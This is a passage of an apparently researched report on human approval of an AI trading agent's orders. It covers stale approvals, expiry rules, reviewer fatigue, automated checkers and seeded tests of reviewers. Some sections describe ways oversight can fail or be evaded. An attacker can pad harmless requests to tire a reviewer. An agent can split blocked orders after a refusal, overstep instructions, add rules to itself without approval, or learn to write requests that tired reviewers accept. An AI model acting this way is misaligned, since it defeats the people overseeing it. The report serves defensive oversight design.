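A stale approval is one that takes effect after the facts it rested on have changed. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when given, but relying on it to pay the claim would now break the rule.

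The approval gate and the software in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) both save an order's exact terms, which keeps the order from changing, but the market can still move before the order is sent. The gate therefore makes a final check before sending, and *Faramesh* (2026) also evaluates an action again after a person has approved it.

Bhadane and colleagues go further and void an approval as soon as any fact behind it changes, even if the fact later changes back. If XYZ falls from $50 to $46 while a request is waiting and then recovers, a final check finds nothing wrong, although the reviewers would probably want to know what caused the fall. In a scripted test on 42 cases, the software found 15 approvals that later events had made invalid. It stopped 14 of the actions in time and compensated for the other after it had taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked anything, so the test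 shows how the method works but not how much it improves on a good final check.

It is hard to predict how quickly an approval will go stale. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, tested automatic approvals in five simulated computer systems, none of them financial. Of the approvals that were right at first, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong eight steps later, depending on the system. They then gave each approval its own lifetime:

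```
lifetime = distance to the nearest unacceptable value / average recent change per step
```

With this rule and a cap on the lifetime, at most 1.8% of approvals went stale in any system. In the one system with a performance comparison, the rule did not reduce performance, while a fixed deadline lowered the average score from −960 to −1,200 because it discarded too many good actions.

For stock prices the rule is too cautious. If the desk wants to reconsider after a move of 50 cents and the price typically changes by 4 cents a minute, the rule gives an approval a lifetime of 12.5 minutes. But ups and downs partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the price change over that time is only about 17 cents. The gate also has access to the current price, so it can wait for the actual move. The desk should still make approvals expire sooner on a volatile day.

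### Expiry times and price bands

The time an approval request can wait for an answer ranges from minutes to years, depending on the system. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* gives colleagues at a business that uses Stripe 14 days to answer, and approvals in Cloudflare's agent software can wait for months or years. *SARC* uses a limit of 600 seconds in its example of a €50,000 purchase order.

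In one open-source trading tool, proposed orders have no expiry and stay pending until the user approves or rejects them. Its documentation, *Trade Approvals*, tells users not to feel pressured to act immediately, but also warns that old orders may become stale and that the system may produce duplicates if the user doesn't respond. It suggests adopting a personal policy, such as rejecting every order more than four hours old.

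A busy person can easily forget such a policy, but a few lines of code could apply it every time. The tool checks orders after approval, but the documentation lists checks such as position limits, and none for the order's age or how far the price has moved. Its sample order is for 15 Apple shares at no more than $178.45. If the strategy proposed the same purchase again the next morning, a user clearing the list of pending orders could approve both and buy 30 shares, and each order might pass the position limit.

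An expiry time is simple, and it guarantees that no approval takes effect days later. If it's too short, it discards sound orders just because reviewers were busy. With a 30-minute expiry, 53% of requests under the desk's 3 of 3 rule would expire before the last answer arrived. The agent would then propose many of them again and lengthen the queue. Two hours would be enough for 99% of requests under that rule, and one hour for 99% under the 2 of 3 rule.

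A price band voids a request when the price has moved too far, however little time has passed. It catches news that an expiry time would miss, but it also voids orders after ordinary fluctuations. With a band of 1% either way, a stock with 30% volatility has about an 18% chance of being outside the band at the end of an hour and about a 35% chance of leaving it at some point during that hour. Voiding requests at the first touch therefore voids about twice as many as checking only at the end. A desk can widen the band for volatile stocks.

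A price band that voids the request after the price falls would be a mistake for a sale that reduces risk, because the fall makes the sale more urgent.

### What silence should mean

When a request expires, the gate can reject the order, pass it to someone else or let it proceed.

Rejection is the right default for most purchases, because the money stays in cash. Zap's *approval workflows* documents open-source agent software in which a request that times out counts as rejected, and the agent gets a message with the reason and carries on. Without that reason, the agent may wrongly conclude that a reviewer considered the order and refused it. The gate should also limit repeat requests, or the agent may submit the same order several times while the reviewer is away.

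Passing an unanswered request to a deputy helps most with the longest waits. If one reviewer takes 20 minutes on average, 5% of requests wait more than an hour. If a deputy with the same average gets the request after 15 minutes and either can answer, the mean wait falls only to about 15 minutes, but the share above an hour falls to 0.5%. The deputy may know less about the position, though, and passing the request on doesn't help if both are asleep.

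Letting an order proceed when no one answers keeps absent reviewers from holding it up, but it also lets orders through without approval when reviewers are busiest. *SARC* rejects this default for that reason. An agent that sends too many requests, even by accident, could overwhelm its reviewers and get its orders through unchecked.

But rejecting an order can be dangerous too. Shraga and colleagues point out that a held action "is not inherently safe". Suppose the example desk is fully invested when the market starts to fall. The agent sells $200,000 of stock, and the desk's rules then hold further sales for approval. If the remaining $800,000 falls 3% before anyone answers, the desk loses $24,000. Trading with borrowed money can make this worse, because the broker may sell the account's holdings if the customer doesn't act in time.

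Half-finished changes are also risky. If the agent proposes moving a stop-loss order from $45 to $47, the software must keep the old order in place until the reviewers approve the change. Otherwise, the holding will have no protection if nobody responds. If the agent proposes replacing one stock with another, the reviewers should approve the sale and the purchase as one request.

The desk might use these settings:

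| Action that waits | Expires after | Price band | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase of a stock, 3 of 3 | 2 hours, or at the close | 1.5% either way | Reject |
| Addition to a large holding, 2 of 3 | 1 hour, or at the close | 1% either way | Reject |
| Sale beyond the day's $200,000 total | 10 minutes | None | Call a deputy, then follow an exit plan that the reviewers approved earlier |
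| Cancellation of a stop-loss order | End of the day | None | Reject and keep the stop-loss order |
| Change to the agent's buying rule | 1 week | None | Reject and keep the old rule |

### Approving trades in advance

If an agent trades once a minute and its reviewer takes 20 minutes to answer, nobody can approve the trades one by one. People can still decide beforehand what the agent may do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval methods, describes systems in which the user decides once on a plan instead of at every step. Users of the coding agent Devin, for example, approve its plan and later review the finished code. A trading desk could similarly approve a plan in the morning and review the trades after the close.

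For XYZ, the plan might look like this:

```
Buy XYZ in the live account
Total:        at most $20,000, in orders of at most $2,000
Price:        between $49.00 and $50.50
Time:         today, 10:30 to 15:30
Ends early:   if the price leaves the range, the company
              publishes news, or any reviewer withdraws the plan
```

The gate enforces every line of the plan in code. The reviewers' delay now comes before the agent chooses when to trade, so each order can go out within seconds. The reviewers also have more time to think. If three people each spend a minute on each of ten orders, they could instead each spend ten minutes studying the plan.

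Each limit covers a risk that the others don't. A budget caps the loss but doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong stock. A dedicated account such as Robinhood's has the same weakness if it is the only limit, because the deposit is in effect a budget that the customer approved in advance. A price range alone doesn't limit how much the agent buys.

When the desk approves a plan, it gives up the chance to look at each order. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times in a row, a reviewer who catches 60% of harmful orders, and judges each one independently, has a 94% chance of stopping at least one of the first three. With a plan, the reviewer has only one chance to see the problem, and missing it exposes $20,000 instead of $2,000. Some mistakes, such as buying the full amount in the first ten minutes, won't be visible in the plan.

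The approval also has to last longer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an action that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. It suggests limiting how long a permission lasts and how many times it can be used, and revoking it when specified events occur. It adds that asking people to renew permissions too often leads them to grant broad standing ones. A daily plan seems a reasonable compromise for a desk whose reviewers are there every morning.

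Approval in advance also solves much of the problem with urgent sales. A stop-loss order works this way, since the desk decides on the sale before it knows when the price will fall. When reviewers approve a large purchase, they can also allow the agent to sell up to half the holding if the price drops 8%, for example, at no more than 1% below the current quote. If the market is open, the agent can then make that sale while the reviewers are asleep, and nobody has to treat their silence as consent.

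## Alert fatigue and how to reduce it

Approving a plan each morning also spares the reviewers many separate requests. When people get many requests and most are harmless, they read them less carefully, which is called alert fatigue. Researchers have studied it among programmers and doctors, but apparently not among people who approve an agent's trades.

### Why reviewers stop reading

A reviewer may approve an order without really reading it because they are tired, approve orders out of habit, rarely see a bad one, or trust the agent. These causes look alike to an observer but need different remedies.

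Reviewers develop a habit when the right answer is nearly always the same. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead doctors to dismiss warnings automatically, including true ones. Tiredness builds up during a long session and fades with rest. If a reviewer misses more problems on Friday afternoon than on Monday morning, tiredness is the more likely cause, because a habit would persist after a weekend off.

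Even a rested reviewer can find it hard to keep looking for harmful orders when they are rare. At the example desk, about one held order in 33 is harmful, so a reviewer can go a day or two without seeing one.

Trusting a system that is usually right is partly reasonable, but the reviewer's job is to find its errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists two related problems, complacency and automation bias. The people who checked circuit boards after a reliable robot had the same problems.

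*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, rather than growing trust. A trading desk should therefore never let its software stop requesting approval for a type of order just because reviewers have always approved it.

### Anthropic's data on coding requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to need users' approval to run most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team customers to "auto mode", in which a language model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

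Users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. About 62% of users had either told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips the checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Of the 20 orders the example desk holds each day, 19.4 are sound on average, so a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. A reviewer with the desk's usual error rates would approve 93%, and one who never read anything would approve 100%. The plan rejections are also hard to interpret, because a programmer may reject a safe plan in favor of a different approach, but people who reject four plans in ten are probably reading them.

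To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
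|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Tiredness can explain only a small part of the failures, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been clicking faster all along.

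The rarity of unsafe requests may have contributed. In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens, half of the requests were unsafe, and volunteers with the plainest screen rejected 45% of those. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and people were different.

The study probably makes human review look worse than it would be at a trading desk. The testers weren't risking their own files or money, and they were reading computer commands, which can be much harder to understand than an order for 60 shares. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and it didn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected. The 13.6% is a poor estimate for traders, but it is a good reason not to assume that a click means someone has read the request.

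Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Some people respond to too many approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

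### False alarms in hospitals and trade surveillance

Hospital software warns doctors about drug allergies, dangerous doses and dangerous drug combinations, but doctors often prescribe the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Experts judged 29% to 100% of those overrides to be appropriate. The override rate is therefore as ambiguous as the approval rate, because a high rate can result from careless doctors or useless alerts.

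In one large teaching hospital, the alerts were mostly at fault. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists checked some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they checked. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused almost half of the alerts.

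Another hospital sorted its alerts by severity. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives the share of alerts at each level that stopped the prescription:

| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Share that stopped the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels reflect how serious the problems were, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the label. But the reminders made up 42% of the alerts and changed almost nothing. The example desk's notices resemble these reminders, so the desk should expect people to ignore most of them and shouldn't rely on one to stop the agent's next bad order.

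Trade surveillance is closer to the work of a trading desk, although its staff mostly look for market abuse in trades that have already happened. In 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), 52% of firms rated the volume of false alarms a high challenge and another 41% a medium one. A global head of trade surveillance described still trying to reduce false alarms from 99% of alerts to 95%, and doubted the value of doing so. Yet that reduction would cut the number of alerts per real case from 100 to 20, if the software still caught the same real cases.

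In a 1LoD survey, one bank estimated that an institution like itself might get 65,000 trade alerts a year, or about 250 per working day. *Survey Sees Compliance “Alert Fatigue”* (Lambert, 2025) reports a smaller survey, in which over 70% of respondents from 20 banks and broker-dealers had false alarm rates above 25%. Companies that sell compliance software were involved in both surveys, and they benefit if banks worry about false alarms. At the example desk, 97% of held orders are sound, a false alarm rate within the range that surveillance staff describe.

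### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Sending more actions to a reviewer can increase the number of dangerous ones that get through if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled this effect with 125 coding actions, 83 of which needed to be either approved by a person or blocked. A language model scored each action's risk. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

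The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already handled:

```
chance of catching = max( 0.2,  1 − 0.02 × max(0, L − C) )
```

L is the number of requests so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before their attention starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th request and 20% by the 65th, then stays at 20%.

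Sending too few actions lets the scoring model's mistakes through, and sending too many wears out the reviewer. Turan looked for the share that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
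| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If a reviewer has a capacity of 25, sending them every action lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when they get only the riskiest 64% of actions.

Turan assumed how reviewers' attention falls as they tire and did not measure it in people. The main result depends on that assumption, since a reviewer whose attention never fell would do best by reviewing every action. The reviewer in the model also starts out perfect and takes no breaks. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than at a real trading desk, and Turan alone decided which ones counted as dangerous. Three language models playing different reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

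The same curve shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. Suppose a desk's cautious policy sends 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. An attacker who places 50 harmless actions before a malicious one has a 40% chance of getting it approved. If the policy sends only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance rises above zero. A trading agent could do the same damage by accident if it generated many harmless orders before a harmful one.

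### How many orders the example desk should hold

On an average day, 199 orders pass the desk's limits. The 20 held for approval include an average of 0.6 harmful orders, and the other 179 include 0.4. The table applies Turan's curve with a capacity of 25. It assumes that the 0.4 is spread evenly across the 179 orders, that a fresh reviewer catches 60% of harmful orders rather than 100%, and that the reviewer starts fresh each morning.

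| Orders one reviewer reads per day | Harmful orders among them | Stopped if attention never falls | Stopped under Turan's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 65 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 199 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

If a reviewer's attention never fell, reading every order would stop the largest number of harmful ones. If attention falls as the curve describes, the best number to read is about 30 a day, and reading all 199 stops fewer harmful orders than reading 20. Fatigue therefore gives the desk a reason to sort its orders by risk, although sorting would let more harmful orders through if the reviewer never tired.

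The answer depends heavily on how many orders a reviewer can read before their attention begins to fall, which nobody has measured for this work. If that number were 80, reading all 199 orders would stop as many harmful ones as reading 20, but the reviewer would take ten times as long and reject far more sound orders.

The remedy also depends on whether the decline comes from tiredness or habit. If it comes from habit, and the count of reviewed orders carries over each day, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 orders would reach it on the second day, even at 20 orders a day. By the fifth day the reviewer would catch only 12% of harmful orders. A night's rest wouldn't help, so the desk would have to change the work itself.

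### Fewer requests and better groups

The direct evidence for the obvious remedy, cutting the number of requests, is mixed. In Yan's simulated day, volunteers who decided on every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven. Fewer requests didn't make people noticeably more careful, but each group spent only about two minutes on its decisions, which is unlikely to tire anyone. Cutting requests from 200 to 20 is more likely to help than cutting them from 20 to 10.

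A desk should start with the rule that produces the most requests, since one rule may cause half of them, as blood thinners caused half the alerts at the hospital. If reviewers reject almost none of the orders that a rule holds, the rule may be too strict, or the reviewers may not be reading the orders. Before the desk loosens the rule, someone other than those reviewers should recheck a sample of the approved orders, as the hospital's pharmacists did with the overrides.

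Grouping orders into a plan reduces the number of approval requests and gives the reviewer a more interesting decision. Anthropic's 39% rejection rate for plans, against 3% for single actions, is the best sign that people engage with plans. The orders have to belong together, such as a series that builds up one holding over a day. An "approve all" button for twenty unrelated orders would save clicks without making anyone read them. At Citigroup, one click dismissed hundreds of warnings about the mistaken basket.

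### Rotation, breaks and daily caps

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long reviews among several people. They draw on research into automation and human attention, but they didn't test these measures on people who approve an agent's actions.

Turan's curve predicts that dividing a long list of orders among reviewers greatly improves the catch rate. If three reviewers each read a third of the 199 orders, the average catch rate would be 44%, compared with 23% for one person who reads them all. At 20 orders a day, the curve predicts no gain. Reviewers can't divide the orders under a 3 of 3 rule, because all three must approve each one, so a desk with that rule can only shorten the list or bring in more people.

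Rotating reviewers should reduce tiredness more than habit or trust, because a reviewer who returns after a week may go back to approving orders without checking them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge it. For a trader, that could mean choosing and placing some of the desk's orders by hand.

A daily cap on approval requests keeps the agent from overwhelming the reviewers, but orders over the cap have to wait or expire. If the cap is 30 and the agent uses it up on trivial purchases by 11 a.m., an important order has to wait until the next day. The desk can reserve part of the cap for the most serious categories of order and pause the agent when it submits far more requests than usual. Sales that reduce risk shouldn't count toward the cap.

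### Adding an automated first check

An automated first check is a language model, separate from the trading agent, that reviews each order before a person does. Unlike pre-trade limits, it can judge whether an order matches what the desk asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example for coding.

Actions that can do little harm skip the check. For the rest, a model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, erring toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

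| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overstepping missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A similar checker for trading might treat "reduce our exposure to technology" as permission to sell every technology stock the desk owns.

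The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. A trading desk could likewise give its checker the saved rules, the exact order and the broker's figures, but not the agent's reason for the order. The checker and the agent should also use models from different companies, though the two models may still make some of the same mistakes.

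The next table applies the two-stage rates to the 20 held orders. It assumes that a trading checker would achieve those rates, which nobody has shown, and that the checker and the person err independently.

| Who decides on the 20 held orders | Orders a person reads | Harmful orders stopped | Sound orders rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Checker alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
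| Person reads only the orders the checker flags, and may release them | 0.6 | 0.30 | Under 0.01 |
| Both must approve | 19.4 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

Showing people only the flagged orders is the least safe of these arrangements, because a harmful order gets through if either the checker or the person misses it. The person might catch more than 60% of the harmful orders when the list is short and most of it is harmful, but would have to catch nearly all of them to match the checker alone.

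Requiring both to approve stops the most, but the gain could be smaller than the table shows. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands the checker had allowed. If the desk's reviewer caught a similar 5% of what the checker missed, the two together would stop about 0.50, roughly the same as the checker alone.

The fast filter may be more useful for the 179 orders that nobody would otherwise review beforehand. At Anthropic's rates, it would flag about 16 of them a day, including nearly all of the remaining harmful ones. A person who also read those would have 36 requests a day instead of 20 and would stop about 0.22 more harmful orders a day. The filter should only add orders to the queue and never release one that the desk's rules hold, so that its mistakes can't weaken the rules.

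*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. This is often useful in coding, but a trading agent might split a blocked order into smaller ones. Claude Code returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and a trading desk could pause its agent after a similar number of blocked orders.

### Should a checker replace the person?

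Anthropic argues that auto mode matched or outperformed human approval on every measure it tested. 1LoD similarly argues that in financial surveillance, requiring people to oversee software that reads far more data than they can may just move the bottleneck. An automated checker doesn't get tired, and a trading desk that relies on inattentive reviewers is less protected than it seems.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that human review often fails, but they blame systems that give people too much to read and too little help, and they want developers and employers to fix those conditions. They also worry about the effects of people doing less of the work themselves. A reviewer who no longer trades may lose the ability to recognize a bad trade. If developers count approvals as successes when they train an agent, the agent may learn to write requests that tired people accept.

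Banks are cautious as well. One head of trade surveillance told 1LoD that their bank would never let an outside provider sort its alerts, because it would lose control of a core process. In the foreword to the same survey, Richard Littlechild of the FCA calls technology "an enhancer, not a replacement" for human judgment.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its account of building auto mode, it writes that the checker is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful review of such systems, and that people who already check every action carefully may be worse off with it.

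The dispute is therefore largely about which reviewer to compare with the checker. Anthropic compared it with people who were mostly clicking through. Mitchell and colleagues have in mind a reviewer with time, skill and good information, but they didn't measure how well such a reviewer performs. No published study compares a checker with a rested trader who handles 20 requests a day, sees the evidence against each order and has money at stake.

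For now, a trading desk risks least by using an automated checker on orders that no one would otherwise read. For first purchases, large holdings and changes to the agent's rules, it should keep human reviewers and let the checker block orders too. Mistakes there cost more, and 20 requests a day is far fewer than a busy programmer gets. The desk will have good reason to reconsider human review if seeded tests (harmless fake orders made to look bad) show that the reviewers catch almost nothing the checker misses.

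## Testing whether the oversight works

Even with well-sorted orders, a clear approval card and a sensible approval rule, a desk may still not know how many harmful orders its reviewers would stop. Zhang's account of AllPath, which traded with pretend money, is the fullest published record of a trading agent under human approval.

### AllPath with and without approval

Every night, AllPath reviews the day's trading and can propose changes to its own trading rules. From August 11 to 27, 2026, each change waited for Zhang's approval. From the evening of August 27 until October 2, changes took effect automatically if they passed checks in code.

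| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 2.5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Changes the nightly review proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Changes that took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Changes Zhang rejected | 2 | None, because none waited |
| Time from proposal to decision | Median 8.8 hours, from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours | About 2 minutes |

The number of changes rose partly because the nightly review began covering a second account in mid-September. That account mirrors Zhang's real holdings but never sends an order.

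The code checks rejected no changes in either period, because they test only whether a change is well formed. Both of Zhang's rejections were about the market. Chip stocks had risen well above the agent's planned buying prices, so it proposed buying near the current price instead. Zhang thought the rise was part of a cycle and preferred to wait for a fall. One of the four approved changes fixed an error in the limits on a holding's size, which had been written as percentages where the software expected fractions. The software read a 12% limit as 1,200% of the account, so the limit could never apply.

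In the second period the agent added 19 rules without approval. Zhang removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. One night the agent added the same exit rule to four strategies, and Zhang removed all four a little over a week later. So human review continued, but only after the rules had gone live. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, and Zhang might have approved the same rules if the agent had asked first.

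Only 12 stock orders went through approval, and Zhang approved 11. One rejection in 12 is consistent with a long-run rejection rate anywhere from under 1% to about 38%, so we can learn almost nothing from these orders about how well a person reviews trades.

The comparison between the two periods is also weak. The market changed between them, no real money was at risk, and Zhang was the operator, the only reviewer and an author of the study. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns or claim that either arrangement was safer. The study reports no seeded tests, so the share of harmful changes that Zhang would have caught is unknown.

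### Faults that never reached the reviewer

Before release, an independent reviewer tried to break the code and found 13 of the 20 faults that Zhang lists. Six appeared only in live operation, and some of those passed every check.

The most dangerous fault involved stop-losses. For days, all four of AllPath's live strategies had the status "draft". The software monitored only "active" strategies, so none of their stop-losses could have triggered, yet every page displayed the strategies as normal. Reviewers could not have caught this by reading requests, because the fault produced none. AllPath now puts a "not monitored" badge on such strategies.

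In the case of the orders that never existed, AllPath also used up five single-use rules, which would have stayed inactive until a person reset them. Zhang found both faults by hand, so a desk's daily comparison with the broker's records should also cover stop-losses and alert a person if any are missing.

### Why the approval rate says little

During the second period, rule changes that came out of Zhang's chats with the agent still needed approval. Zhang approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced three others. Zhang had presumably asked for many of these changes, so the 98% approval rate may not indicate rubber-stamping.

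A perfect reviewer at the example desk would approve 97% of the held orders. Someone who rejects every 33rd order without reading any would approve just as many, but would catch only about 3% of the harmful ones.

Rechecking approved orders is a much slower way to tell these two people apart than running seeded tests. A single reviewer with the desk's usual error rates approves about 18.7 orders a day, of which 0.24 are harmful, so a colleague who rechecked 100 approved orders would expect to find about one that the reviewer should have stopped.

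Several measures together give a better picture than the approval rate:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of seeded bad orders that the reviewer rejects | The tests may be too easy |
| False rejection rate | Share of sound orders that the reviewer rejects | Someone may judge "sound" by later profit |
| Decision time | Time from opening the card to voting | A slow reviewer may just have been on the phone |
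| Expired requests | Share of requests that run out of time, by type of order | Reviewers can lower it by approving everything |
| Agreement | Share of requests on which reviewers vote the same way | Reviewers who approve everything always agree |
| Later reversals | Share of actions that a person undoes within a month | People also change their minds for good reasons |

A second person can measure false rejections by rechecking every rejected order, since a reviewer at the example desk rejects only one or two a day. The reviewer's reason for each rejection helps with this check. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organizations to log each time a person overrides an AI system and why. The guidance concerns decisions about people, such as loan applications, but a similar log would suit a trading desk too.

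Agreement between reviewers is most useful on seeded tests. On real held orders, two independent reviewers with the desk's error rates would agree about 89% of the time, and two who never read anything would agree 100% of the time. Suppose all three reviewers vote on the same 60 seeded tests, and each misses 40%. All three would miss about four of the same tests if their mistakes are independent, and about 13 if they have the shared blind spot described earlier. If the count is near 13, the desk would know that it needs different sources or different specialists rather than a fourth reviewer.

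### Fake threats on airport screens

Airports have the same measurement problem, because real bombs almost never appear in hand luggage. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that regulators in many countries require it. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake item.

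The best evidence on whether this works as a measurement comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analyzed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added a fake to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores on the fakes with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

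Screeners who found more of the fakes also found more of the real items. A score on the fakes that was one standard deviation higher went with almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. A screener who would otherwise catch 79% of the real items, the average in the covert tests, would catch about 85%. But screeners scored higher on the fakes than in the covert tests, so one who finds 90% of the fakes will probably find fewer than 90% of the real threats. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

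It is less clear whether the fakes make screeners better. They should help in principle, because screeners see threat images more often. The average score rose over the four years, but the screeners may have just learned to recognize the images. There was no group without fakes for comparison. Screeners in related research judged about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic.

Feedback on missed faults may help more directly. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They had fixed 28% of the silent defects in that round and fixed 51% in the next. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they recognized far more of the defects. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and some from knowing that there were defects to find, since one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" after seeing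 the results.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that AI companies have tested their automated monitors with planted faults but have not published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. It proposes such tests and points to medical laboratories as another precedent, since US rules require them to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

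### Running a seeded test safely

A seeded test must never become a real order. When Anthropic showed 1,053 testers a dangerous command, it changed only the text on the screen, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. A trading desk shouldn't put false text on a real order, because a reviewer who approved it would release a trade they hadn't seen. The test should be a separate request with no order behind it:

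```
release(r):
    if r.is_test:
        record the votes, reveal the answer and stop
    continue with the usual checks and send the order
```

As a second safeguard, the gate can keep its tests in a separate database that the component that holds the broker key can't read. Before using this on the live system, the desk should approve a few tests in the paper trading account and confirm that the broker received nothing.

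A test could then run like this:

1. Someone who doesn't review orders writes the test and records the fault and the right answer. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying past near misses as well as inventing faults. For a real case, a person with plenty of time should first work out what the reviewers ought to have done.
2. The gate shows the test on an ordinary card with live prices and the desk's true holdings. Only the order or the agent's reason should be wrong, or a reviewer who checks the broker's app will spot the fake immediately.
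3. The reviewers know that the desk runs tests, but not when.
4. After the last vote, the gate tells all of them that it was a test and what the fault was. If it told Ana as soon as she voted, she could warn Ben and Carla.
5. The person in charge of the test stays within reach throughout. A reviewer who believes the order is real may stop the agent or start selling shares, and someone has to be able to tell them the truth at once.

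The gate should withdraw a waiting test if the market becomes busy, so that the test doesn't delay a real decision. The gate should also keep tests out of the agent's records. AllPath writes lessons for itself from its trading history, and a fake order in that history could teach such an agent something false.

Tests that use fake threats can cause people to miss real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a baggage screener may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. A trader could instead dismiss an outrageous real order as a test. Reviewers should therefore reject or report every bad order as if it were real, even when they are sure it is a test.

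### How many tests are enough

If the example desk runs one test a day, reviewers see 21 requests instead of 20. Bad orders, real and fake, then make up about one request in 13 instead of one in 33. The desk collects 60 tests in about three months.

Suppose a reviewer catches all 60. The true miss rate could still be about 5%, because someone who misses 5% of bad orders has a 4.6% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times). The usual upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence, is:

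```
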